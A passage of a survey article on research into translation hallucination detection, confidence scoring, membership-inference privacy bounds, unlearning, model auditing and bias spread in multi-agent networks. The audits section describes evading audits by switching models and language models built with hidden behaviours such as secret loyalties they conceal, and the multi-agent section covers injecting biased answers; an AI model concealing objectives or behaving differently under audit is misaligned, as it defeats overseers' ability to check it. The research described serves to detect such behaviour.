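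Filtering therefore raised the average translation quality for unfamiliar languages but lowered it for unfamiliar subjects. Darrin and colleagues set each threshold to keep about 80 percent of the familiar inputs. Without reference texts, RAINPROOF discarded 83 percent of the sentences in unfamiliar languages, which raised the average BLEU from 18.3 to 33.6. With reference texts, it discarded 63 percent of the texts on unfamiliar subjects, but the average fell from 43.3 to 37.4 because the discarded translations were, on average, better than those it kept. Filtering by maximum softmax lowered the average further, to 33.4.

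Over all inputs, RAINPROOF without reference texts raised BLEU from 48.1 to 54.8 by discarding 32 percent of the inputs. Filtering by the output's likelihood alone did slightly better, reaching 55.3 by discarding 26 percent, though Darrin and colleagues had fine-tuned the model further for that test.

RAINPROOF did much worse on BLOOMZ, a large language model that follows instructions. With German as the unfamiliar language, RAINPROOF's AUROC was 58 without reference texts and 71 with them. The Mahalanobis distance scored 66.

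### Translations detached from the source

A translation model can also fail on ordinary input. One German sentence in a test set invited hotel guests to open the windows and breathe deeply, and the model translated it into English as "The staff were very friendly and helpful." Translation researchers call fluent output that is detached from the source sentence a hallucination.

In *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* (2022), Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues looked for signs of hallucination in cross-attention, which sets how much each source word contributes to the next output word. The weights for each output word sum to one, so averaging them over the whole output gives a single distribution over the source. A good translation draws on most of the source sentence. When the output has little to do with the source, the weights often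 concentrate on a few irrelevant tokens, such as punctuation or the marker that ends the sentence.

Optimal transport measures the difference between two distributions as the lowest cost of turning one into the other by moving probability. Guerreiro and colleagues used two versions. In the first, the target is the uniform distribution and moving a unit of probability costs 1, however far it goes. The distance then equals the total variation distance,

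W(π, u) = ½ Σⱼ |πⱼ − 1/n|,

where πⱼ is the average attention to source word j and n is the number of source words. For a source of four words, attention of (0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.94) is 0.69 from uniform, because 0.69 of the weight has to leave the last word. Attention of (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2) is only 0.10 from uniform.

But even good translations don't spread their attention evenly, so the other version compares the new translation's attention with that of good translations by the same model. It weights each amount of attention moved by the number of positions it moves. If (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2) is the good translation, the distance from (0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.94) is 1.58. With the peak on the first word instead of the last, the distance is 1.18, although the two peaked distributions are equally far from uniform.

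The detector draws on 250,000 translations that an automatic quality metric rated highly. For each new translation, it picks up to 1,000 of these whose length is within 10 percent of the new one's and averages the four smallest distances to them. The length filter matters most for translations that keep repeating a phrase. Such a translation is too long for its source, so its attention looks unusual compared with that of normal translations of the same length. Without the filter, AUROC fell from 84.2 to 80.7.

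The combined detector starts with the distance to uniform. If that distance is above the 99.9th percentile for good translations, the detector rescales it and uses it as the score. Otherwise, the score is the distance to good translations.

The test set had 3,415 German-to-English translations with human annotations. Of these, 118 were fully detached from the source, 90 were strongly detached and 86 were repetitive. Another 1,073 had other errors, and 2,048 were correct. The table gives AUROC as a percentage, except in the second column, which gives the percentage of other translations that a detector flags when it catches 90 percent of the hallucinations.

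| Detector | All types | False alarms | Fully detached | Strongly detached | Repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to uniform | 80.4 | 72.2 | 96.4 | 72.2 | 69.8 |
| Distance to good translations | 84.2 | 48.2 | 88.2 | 77.6 | 87.8 |
| Combined | 87.2 | 47.6 | 96.6 | 78.9 | 85.7 |
| Output probability | 83.4 | 59.0 | 95.6 | 80.2 | 71.1 |
| ALTI+ | 84.3 | 66.3 | 98.2 | 73.8 | 71.4 |
| CometKiwi | 87.0 | 53.6 | 87.8 | 81.8 | 93.0 |
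| LaBSE | 91.7 | 26.9 | 98.9 | 89.7 | 84.6 |

The first five detectors use only the translation model. ALTI+ estimates how much the source text contributed to each output word. CometKiwi and LaBSE are separate models. CometKiwi was trained on more than a million human quality ratings. LaBSE, which compares the meaning of sentences across languages, was trained on billions of sentences.

The combination works because the distance to uniform detects fully detached output and the distance to good translations detects repetition. But it also flagged nearly half of the other translations, which is far too many for most uses, even if some of those had real errors. The detector missed mild repetition, such as "in design and design", and exact copies of the source. It missed the copies because the attention moves along the sentence word by word, as it should in a good translation. A simple text comparison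 would catch them.

Other groups soon found that comparing meanings worked better than looking at attention. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (2022) reports that sentence similarity gave the best results, although ALTI nearly matched it on fully detached output. On *HalOmi* (2023), a benchmark covering several language pairs, the optimal-transport method's performance fell close to chance. One possible reason is that the translation model there generally put a lot of attention on the end-of-sentence marker, but removing the marker from the calculation did not help much. BLASER-QE, which predicts how similar two sentences in different languages are in meaning, matched the best detectors for widely used languages and beat them for languages with little training data. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference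 Optimization* (2025) still treated a version of BLASER as the state of the art and used it to collect bad translations for training.

Researchers have continued to use optimal transport. *OTTAWA* (2024) uses it to align words and detect omissions as well as hallucinations, and *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (2026) extends it to summaries.

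The original experiments used a translation model with about 77 million parameters. Large language models fail differently: according to later work by Guerreiro, cited in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026), when they fail, they mostly translate into the wrong language, add too much text or don't translate at all. Most large language models also lack a separate cross-attention mechanism, so the method can't be used on them without changes.

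### Scoring an answer together with its confidence

A user who can reject a language model's answers needs both a good answer and a confidence estimate she can act on. Researchers usually measure these separately. *ECUASn* (Estienne, Ernst and colleagues, 2026), which Piantanida co-authored, proposed a single score for both.

Suppose that accepting a wrong answer costs 1, accepting a correct one costs nothing, and rejecting any answer costs γ. If the system's stated confidence is q, the risk of error is supposedly u = 1 − q, so the user should accept when u is at most γ. Different users have different values of γ. ECUAS therefore adds up the costs over all values from 0 to 1, with weights proportional to γⁿ⁻¹. The choice of n determines how much the quality of the confidence matters. With n = 0 and many possible answers, the cost is

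- u for a correct answer
- u − ln u for a wrong answer.

The u term is the penalty from users with a low γ, who reject the answer. The −ln u term is the penalty from the other users, who accept a wrong answer. At 90 percent confidence, the total penalty is 0.1 for a correct answer and about 2.4 for a wrong one. At 99 percent, the penalty for a wrong answer rises to 4.6.

A system therefore gets the lowest average penalty when its reported confidence matches its accuracy. If it is right 70 percent of the time, its average penalty is 0.66 when it reports 70 percent confidence, 0.79 when it reports 90 percent and 1.39 when it reports 99 percent.

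The most common existing measure of the whole system, the area under the risk–coverage curve, doesn't penalise such exaggeration. To draw the curve, a researcher accepts answers from most to least confident and plots the error rate among the accepted answers against the share accepted. Only the order of the answers affects the curve, so it stays the same if a system changes confidences of 60, 70 and 80 percent to 97, 98 and 99 percent. In one test by Estienne and colleagues, recalibrating an overconfident image classifier improved its ECUAS from 0.97 to 0.50, where lower is better and a system that ignores the input scores 1. The area under the curve got slightly worse, from 0.082 to 0.092.

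They also tested four language models on 455 trivia questions from TriviaQA. They checked the answers by hand because automatic marking was often wrong and changed the ranking of the systems. They measured confidence in three ways, using the probability of the generated tokens, the probability of "true" when they asked the model whether its answer was correct, and a confidence score that the model wrote out. Each cell gives the risk–coverage area and then ECUAS with n = 0. Lower is better for both.

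| Model | Token probability | True-or-false question | Stated number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.070 / 0.48 | 0.061 / 0.50 | 0.101 / 0.82 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.227 / 0.58 | 0.073 / 0.43 | 0.673 / 0.59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.025 / 0.27 | 0.026 / 0.57 | 0.024 / 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.015 / 0.21 | 0.031 / 0.45 | 0.016 / 0.50 |

For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the three areas are almost equal, but the ECUAS costs differ by a factor of two. Asking for a number gave the lowest error rate for every model, though only by two to five answers out of 455, and it never gave the lowest ECUAS cost.

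The area of 0.673 for Ministral looks wrong. Accepting answers in random order would give an area of about 0.23, the error rate, and these confidences ranked answers better than chance. Many answers with the same stated confidence may have distorted the calculation.

ECUAS has its own weakness, because its ranking of methods can depend on n. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model's stated confidence is the worst of the three methods with n = 0 and the best with n = 1. Estienne and colleagues recommend n = 0 where a confident error would do serious harm. They also acknowledge that a user who sets a threshold by trial and error may not need calibrated confidence.

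Researchers had already found that measures of confidence in free text worked better when they grouped answers by meaning. Estienne and colleagues' analysis also explains why, by deriving this grouping from the penalties for accepting and rejecting answers. For example, if a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5 and "It's Paris" a probability of 0.4, the confidence should be 0.9, because both answers are correct or wrong together.

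### Confident errors

ECUAS penalizes a system heavily for a confident error, but only after someone has marked the answer as wrong. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, give the usual argument for using uncertainty to detect errors beforehand: language models tend to produce plausible but false answers when they lack knowledge, instead of declining to answer. Kang and colleagues also distinguish this lack of knowledge from uncertainty in the question itself. If someone asks for the name of any French city, a model may spread its probability over many correct answers.

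One common way to detect hallucinations is to ask a model the same question many times and check whether its answers agree. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, found that how well individual scores performed varied a lot between models and datasets. They got more consistent results by turning several scores into p-values and combining them, much as Dadalto and colleagues had merged their image detectors. But most of these scores measure agreement between answers, so a model that gives the same wrong answer 20 times will look reliable on those scores.

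In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) examined such persistent errors directly. They put questions to two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, in up to 30 wordings and with varied instructions and settings. If any variant produced the correct answer, they classed the original error as a "semantic illusion". If none did and the model never expressed doubt, they called it a "confabulation". If none did but the model expressed doubt at least once, for example by answering "I don't know", they put the error in a third group.

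Seven detectors that rely on uncertainty gave their highest average scores to the group with expressed doubt. When one of the instructions allowed the model to say "I don't know", the share of errors that were confabulations fell from 36 to 4 percent, but the detectors missed an average of 50.4 percent of those that remained. The standard deviation across the seven detectors was 33.5 points, so this average is a poor guide to any one of them.

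Kim and colleagues count it as a failure when a detector flags an answer that expresses doubt, because they define hallucinations as confident. But flagging such an answer is reasonable for a reject option. The missed confabulations are the more serious problem, since the user gets no warning from the wording or the detector.

The limit from total variation distance also applies here, so a detector needs a signal that differs between confident errors and confident correct answers. Kim and colleagues found that, among the uncertainty signals, those from a model's internal states detected confabulations best. Guerreiro and colleagues also used signals from inside the model, whereas RAINPROOF used only its output probabilities.

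### Judging summaries and spotting AI-written text

Piantanida has also worked on measuring the quality of generated text. InfoLM, by Colombo, Clavel and Piantanida (2022), compares a text with a human-written reference. For each of the two, it hides every word in turn, has a pretrained language model assign probabilities to the words that could fill the gap, and averages these distributions. The score is the distance between the two averages, so a text can score well even if its wording differs from the reference. RAINPROOF took its averaging step from InfoLM. COSMIC (2024), by Darrin, Piantanida and others, needs no reference. It estimates the mutual information between source texts and their summaries, reasoning that a good summary should let a reader reach the same decisions as the full text. However, mutual information does not measure style, so a summary in a secret code could have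 as much of it as a readable one.

MOSAIC (2025), by Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida, is a method for detecting AI-written text. Early detectors used one language model and labelled text as AI-written if the model assigned it a high probability. Later ones compared the probabilities from two models, but their performance depended on which two were used. MOSAIC combines several models, with weights derived from information theory, so that the detector depends less on any single one.

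## Measuring privacy leaks and auditing models, 2021 to 2026

### Membership inference

Piantanida's privacy research uses the same statistics from an attacker's point of view. In membership inference, an attacker who has a trained model and one person's record tries to find out whether the record was in the training data. If a clinic trained the model on its cancer patients, learning that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis.

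Aubinais, Gassiat and Piantanida (2023), in *Fundamental Limits of Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, treated the attack as a hypothesis test. Let θ be the parameters of a model trained on n records, z₁ one of those records and z₀ a fresh record from the same source. The attacker sees either (θ, z₁) or (θ, z₀) and must decide which. Because both records come from the same source, the attacker can distinguish the pairs only by the dependence between record and parameters. This is the "testing against independence" of Piantanida's 2016 work, with a trained model as one of the two variables.

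Let Δ be the total variation distance between the distributions of the two pairs. If both cases are equally likely, the best possible attacker is right with probability (1 + Δ)/2. With Δ = 0.2, this attacker is right 60 percent of the time. Aubinais and colleagues define security as 1 − Δ, or 0.8 in this example. They use a weighted version of the distance when the two cases are not equally likely or when identifying members matters more than recognizing non-members.

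This definition covers every possible attack and assumes the attacker knows the training method and the data distribution. It applies to a training procedure, averaged over the datasets it might receive, rather than to a single trained model. For a single known dataset the question would be trivial, because an attack could use a list of the training records and always be right.

The average also runs over records, so it can hide differences between them. A Δ of 0.2 could mean that every record is slightly exposed, or that one in five is fully exposed and the rest not at all. In the second case, an attacker who is right 60 percent of the time would be certain about a fifth of the people and guessing about the others. Aubinais and colleagues cite evidence that models mostly memorise unusual records, so uneven exposure is more realistic.

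### When models leak

Earlier work, including a paper by Del Grosso, Piantanida and others, had connected successful attacks with overfitting, where a model does much better on its training data than on fresh data. The attacker can exploit this by calling a record a member whenever the model's loss (its error on that record) is below a threshold t. For even odds, Aubinais and colleagues proved that

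security ≤ α + P(loss on a fresh record ≤ t),

where α is the share of training records with a loss above t. Suppose 99 percent of training records fall below the threshold, but only 5 percent of fresh ones do. Security is then at most 0.06, and this simple attack is right 97 percent of the time.

They proved a stronger result for regression. If the quantity to predict contains continuous random noise, security falls to zero as the training loss does, because a model can match the noise exactly only on records it has seen. In a simulation with a small network, the loss fell below one millionth on all the training records but on almost none of the fresh ones. The regression result doesn't cover classification, where a good model can also have a very low loss on a fresh record.

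Leakage is limited when each record has little influence. Some procedures, such as linear regression with more records than dimensions, use the data only through averages. For these, Δ is at most roughly a constant divided by √n, so halving the limit takes four times as many records. With fewer records than dimensions, linear regression fits its data perfectly and has no security.

If records can take only certain distinct values, there is a limit for every learning procedure, even one designed to leak:

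Δ ≤ C / (2√n), with C = Σ √(pₖ(1 − pₖ)),

where pₖ is the probability of value k. With 100 equally likely values, C is about 10, and a dataset of 10,000 records keeps the attacker to at most 52.5 percent at even odds. With a million equally likely values, C is about 1,000. The limit on Δ is then 5, which excludes nothing. Aubinais and colleagues suggest that making data discrete can improve security, but the formula guarantees this only if the categories are coarse enough for most values to occur many times.

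These results assume that the records are independent draws from one distribution and that the training procedure doesn't depend on their order. The constant in the limit for averages also depends on the unknown distribution, so a developer can't get a guarantee for her own model directly from the limit.

Differential privacy, the best-known formal protection, limits how much any one record can change the probability of any result. A smaller value of the parameter ε makes this limit stricter. At even odds, the general bound in the paper guarantees a security of about 0.89 when ε is 0.1, but no security once ε reaches 0.69. Aubinais and colleagues describe such bounds as loose, so the true security may be much higher.

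### Does compression protect the data?

Estimating Δ for a real network takes a lot of computation. *An Indicator of Membership Inference Security in Post-Training Quantized Models* (Aubinais, Formont and colleagues, 2025) introduces a substitute for Δ that takes less. It applies to quantized models, which store each parameter with fewer bits to save memory. Since quantization discards information, it might also hide the training data.

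A quantized model has a finite number of possible settings, and training in effect picks the one with the lowest loss. One record affects the result only if it changes which setting wins, and that is likely only when the race is close. The indicator measures how close it is:

r = ½ minₖ (Gₖ² / Vₖ).

Gₖ is the average difference between the loss of setting k and that of the best setting, and Vₖ is the variance of this difference across records. If a rival setting's loss is higher by 0.02 on average and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.2, r is at most 0.005. If the average difference is 0.04 instead, r is at most 0.02.

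A higher r should mean more security because, under technical conditions, Δ shrinks at least about as fast as e^(−rn) when the dataset is large. But this is only an upper limit on the leak, and comparing two upper limits doesn't show which of two quantization methods leaks more. The ranking therefore needs support from experiments.

Even a one-bit network with 100 parameters has 2¹⁰⁰ possible settings, so Aubinais and colleagues estimated r from quantized snapshots of the model during training. On artificial data, they compared how this estimate and a classifier trained to recognise members ranked quantization methods. The rank correlation averaged 0.86, where 1 means the same order. The estimate needed about 15 trained networks to give a stable ranking, while the classifier needed about 150.

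They then turned to drug discovery, where a company may want to share a model without revealing which molecules it has studied. They fine-tuned 20 copies of a half-billion-parameter language model to describe molecules and to generate them from descriptions. The quantized versions with a higher r were harder to attack, including with LiRA, one of the strongest known attacks, which compares the target with reference models trained on other data.

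The last experiment used small networks that predict molecular properties such as toxicity. Storing parameters with two bits or more preserved performance but did not improve privacy. Restricting each parameter to −1, 0 or 1 (about 1.58 bits) improved privacy but lowered AUROC by roughly 10 percent. None of the methods combined strong performance with high security. On this evidence, compressing a model to four or eight bits can't be relied on to improve privacy.

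### Federated learning and unlearning

In federated learning, participants such as hospitals keep their data and send only model updates to a central server. Pichler, Romanelli, Rey Vega and Piantanida showed in a 2024 paper that a dishonest server can still tell with perfect accuracy whether a given record was in the training data. To keep their records private, participants must therefore also trust the server or limit what their updates can reveal.

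Class unlearning removes a classifier's ability to recognise one category, for instance after a legal demand, without retraining from scratch. *A Universal Source-Free Class Unlearning Framework via Synthetic Embeddings*, on Piantanida's Mila publication list, describes a way to do this without stored images. In place of images, it uses random points in the network's internal representation, labelled by the model. In tests on three image datasets, existing unlearning methods worked almost as well with these points as with images.

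*Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026), by Zahra Dehghani, Mohammadhadi Shateri and colleagues, tests whether unlearning really removes a class from a model. A classifier's last layer turns the internal representation of an input into a score for each label. An unlearning method can cut accuracy on dogs, for example, to zero by moving the boundaries between labels, even if the representation still groups dogs together.

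Dehghani and colleagues try to restore the forgotten class by retraining only the last layer, using only the unlearned model. They generate artificial representations, relabel those near a boundary as the forgotten class, and use confident examples of the other classes to preserve those classes. They prove a condition under which one training step raises the forgotten class's expected score relative to the others.

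Low accuracy on a class therefore does not prove that the class has been erased from the model. Their method needs access to the model's parameters, which users of an online service usually don't have. Recovering the category "dog" is also different from recovering a photograph of a particular dog.

### Audits and benchmarks

The unlearned classifier would have passed a check that used only a standard test set. In *Auditing Is Not Evaluating* (2026), Piantanida and colleagues argue more broadly against relying on such tests. They argue that an audit of a language model needs evidence that is dynamic, contextual, budget-aware and reliable. His coauthors include Golnoosh Farnadi, who founded a laboratory on algorithmic fairness at Mila and McGill.

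According to the abstract published by Mila, standard evaluation tools can mislead auditors, for example by overstating robustness when they rely on fixed prompts instead of adaptive, real-world interaction. If a bank wanted to know whether its chatbot reveals customers' details, a benchmark would send a fixed list of questions and count the leaks, while an adaptive auditor would follow up on a suspicious answer, as an attacker would.

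The proposed framework has four components, which correspond roughly to what the audit covers (Auditing Scope), how the model is questioned (Interactor), how its replies are judged (Evaluator) and what is reported (Output).

Fixed public tests can end up in a model's training data, which makes a high score hard to interpret. Checking whether this has happened is a form of membership inference. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues argue that a company can easily detect an audit and switch to a more compliant model until the audit ends. They propose that auditors use what they already know about the task to detect the switch.

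Good test results may not carry over to actual use. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) argue that a claim about alignment should state whether its evidence comes from the model, single responses, interactions or deployment. In a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Zhang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) point to medical systems that scored well on past data but failed in practice, and to others with modest scores that helped patients. They propose using benchmarks to find candidate systems, but not to justify deployment.

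Planning an audit around its budget can reduce the number of queries it needs and make its conclusions more reliable. *Uncovering the Tells* (2026) describes a test for contaminated training data that takes two queries for each token position it checks. If only 5 percent of positions carry a signal, choosing positions at random takes about 20 times as many queries as choosing only the informative ones. *DepthBenchCAD* (2026) reports that, on a fixed budget, checking AI-written design programs more thoroughly can make conclusions about the model less reliable, because it leaves room for fewer tasks and attempts.

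Audits can be unreliable too. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, identify five ways benchmark audits can fail, and warn that an audit can produce a false conclusion without anyone noticing. Readers often can't judge whether an audit is reliable. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a standard form for reporting who did an audit, how, and with what access. According to a summary by MATS, a research training programme, most existing reports leave out crucial context such as the auditors' conflicts of interest.

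The position paper's title draws too sharp a contrast, however, because benchmarks can also test auditors. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models with hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalties, that the models don't reveal when asked. Since the researchers know what they planted, they can measure which auditing tools find it, whereas an audit of an ordinary model has no list of known behaviours to check its results against.

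A more serious problem is that adaptive questioning still reveals only a model's behaviour. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Position* that behavioural evidence cannot verify some claims that regulators now want checked, such as the absence of hidden objectives. In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) call the difference between a model's safe behaviour and its robustness when someone intervenes on its internal representations the "audit gap". The relearning test overcomes this limit for one narrow property, but only because it uses access to the model's parameters.

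### Bias in networks of agents

In *Corrupting Ties*, Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026) audited networks of language models that consult one another. Each network had five copies of the same model, and every copy received the same case and gave a yes-or-no decision with a reason. The three tasks were to predict whether someone earns over $50,000, will reoffend or will return to hospital. Each task used a dataset of 1,000 cases, balanced by gender and true outcome.

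The researchers replaced some agents' answers with biased ones, which were always "yes" for men and "no" for women, with an openly sexist reason. They then compared each run with a normal one to see which later decisions changed. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B, the model that followed the injected bias most clearly.

| Network | How it decides | Replaced answers | Later decisions that changed |
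|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | All see one another, then vote | Four of five agents | 12% on average |
| Mesh | Each sees three others, then all vote | Four of five agents | 10% on average |
| Star | A central agent consults four others | Central agent | 27% of the others', 22% of its own |
| Star | A central agent consults four others | All four others | 13% of the central agent's |
| Chain | Each sees only the previous answer; the last decides | Second agent | 32% of the third agent's |
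| Cycle | A chain that returns to the first agent | Fourth agent | 28% of final decisions |

In the fully connected and mesh networks, replacing the answers of one to three agents had little effect. Chataigner and colleagues recommend connecting agents more densely and having each agent decide independently before it sees the others' answers. The experiment doesn't fully separate the effects of these two safeguards, because all agents in the densely connected networks first decided alone, while most agents in a chain saw another agent's answer before deciding.

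Models also reacted differently. Gemma-4-26B changed many decisions in chains and cycles, but mostly in the opposite direction to the bias. Gemma-4-12B changed up to 20 percent of final decisions in a chain, but in no clear direction. Its changes largely cancelled out, so a standard measure of fairness between men and women barely moved. An auditor who looked only at the final fairness score would have missed many of these changes. Some models also changed many answers between ordinary runs, so the researchers measured this random variation too.

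Reading the agents' reasons would not have been enough to detect the bias either. In the income task, Qwen3-8B sometimes explicitly rejected reasoning based on gender and still reversed a correct decision in the direction of the bias. It dismissed evidence such as education or capital gains as insufficient for women, but accepted weak evidence for men.

The networks were small, all five agents did the same job, and the injected bias was unusually blunt. Subtler bias may spread further. In the cycle, a biased answer changed about 14 percent of decisions when it went directly to the final decision-maker, and twice as many when it first went through another agent. Chataigner and colleagues suggest that the final agent could recognise and resist open sexism but not a paraphrase of it, though they did not test this explanation.
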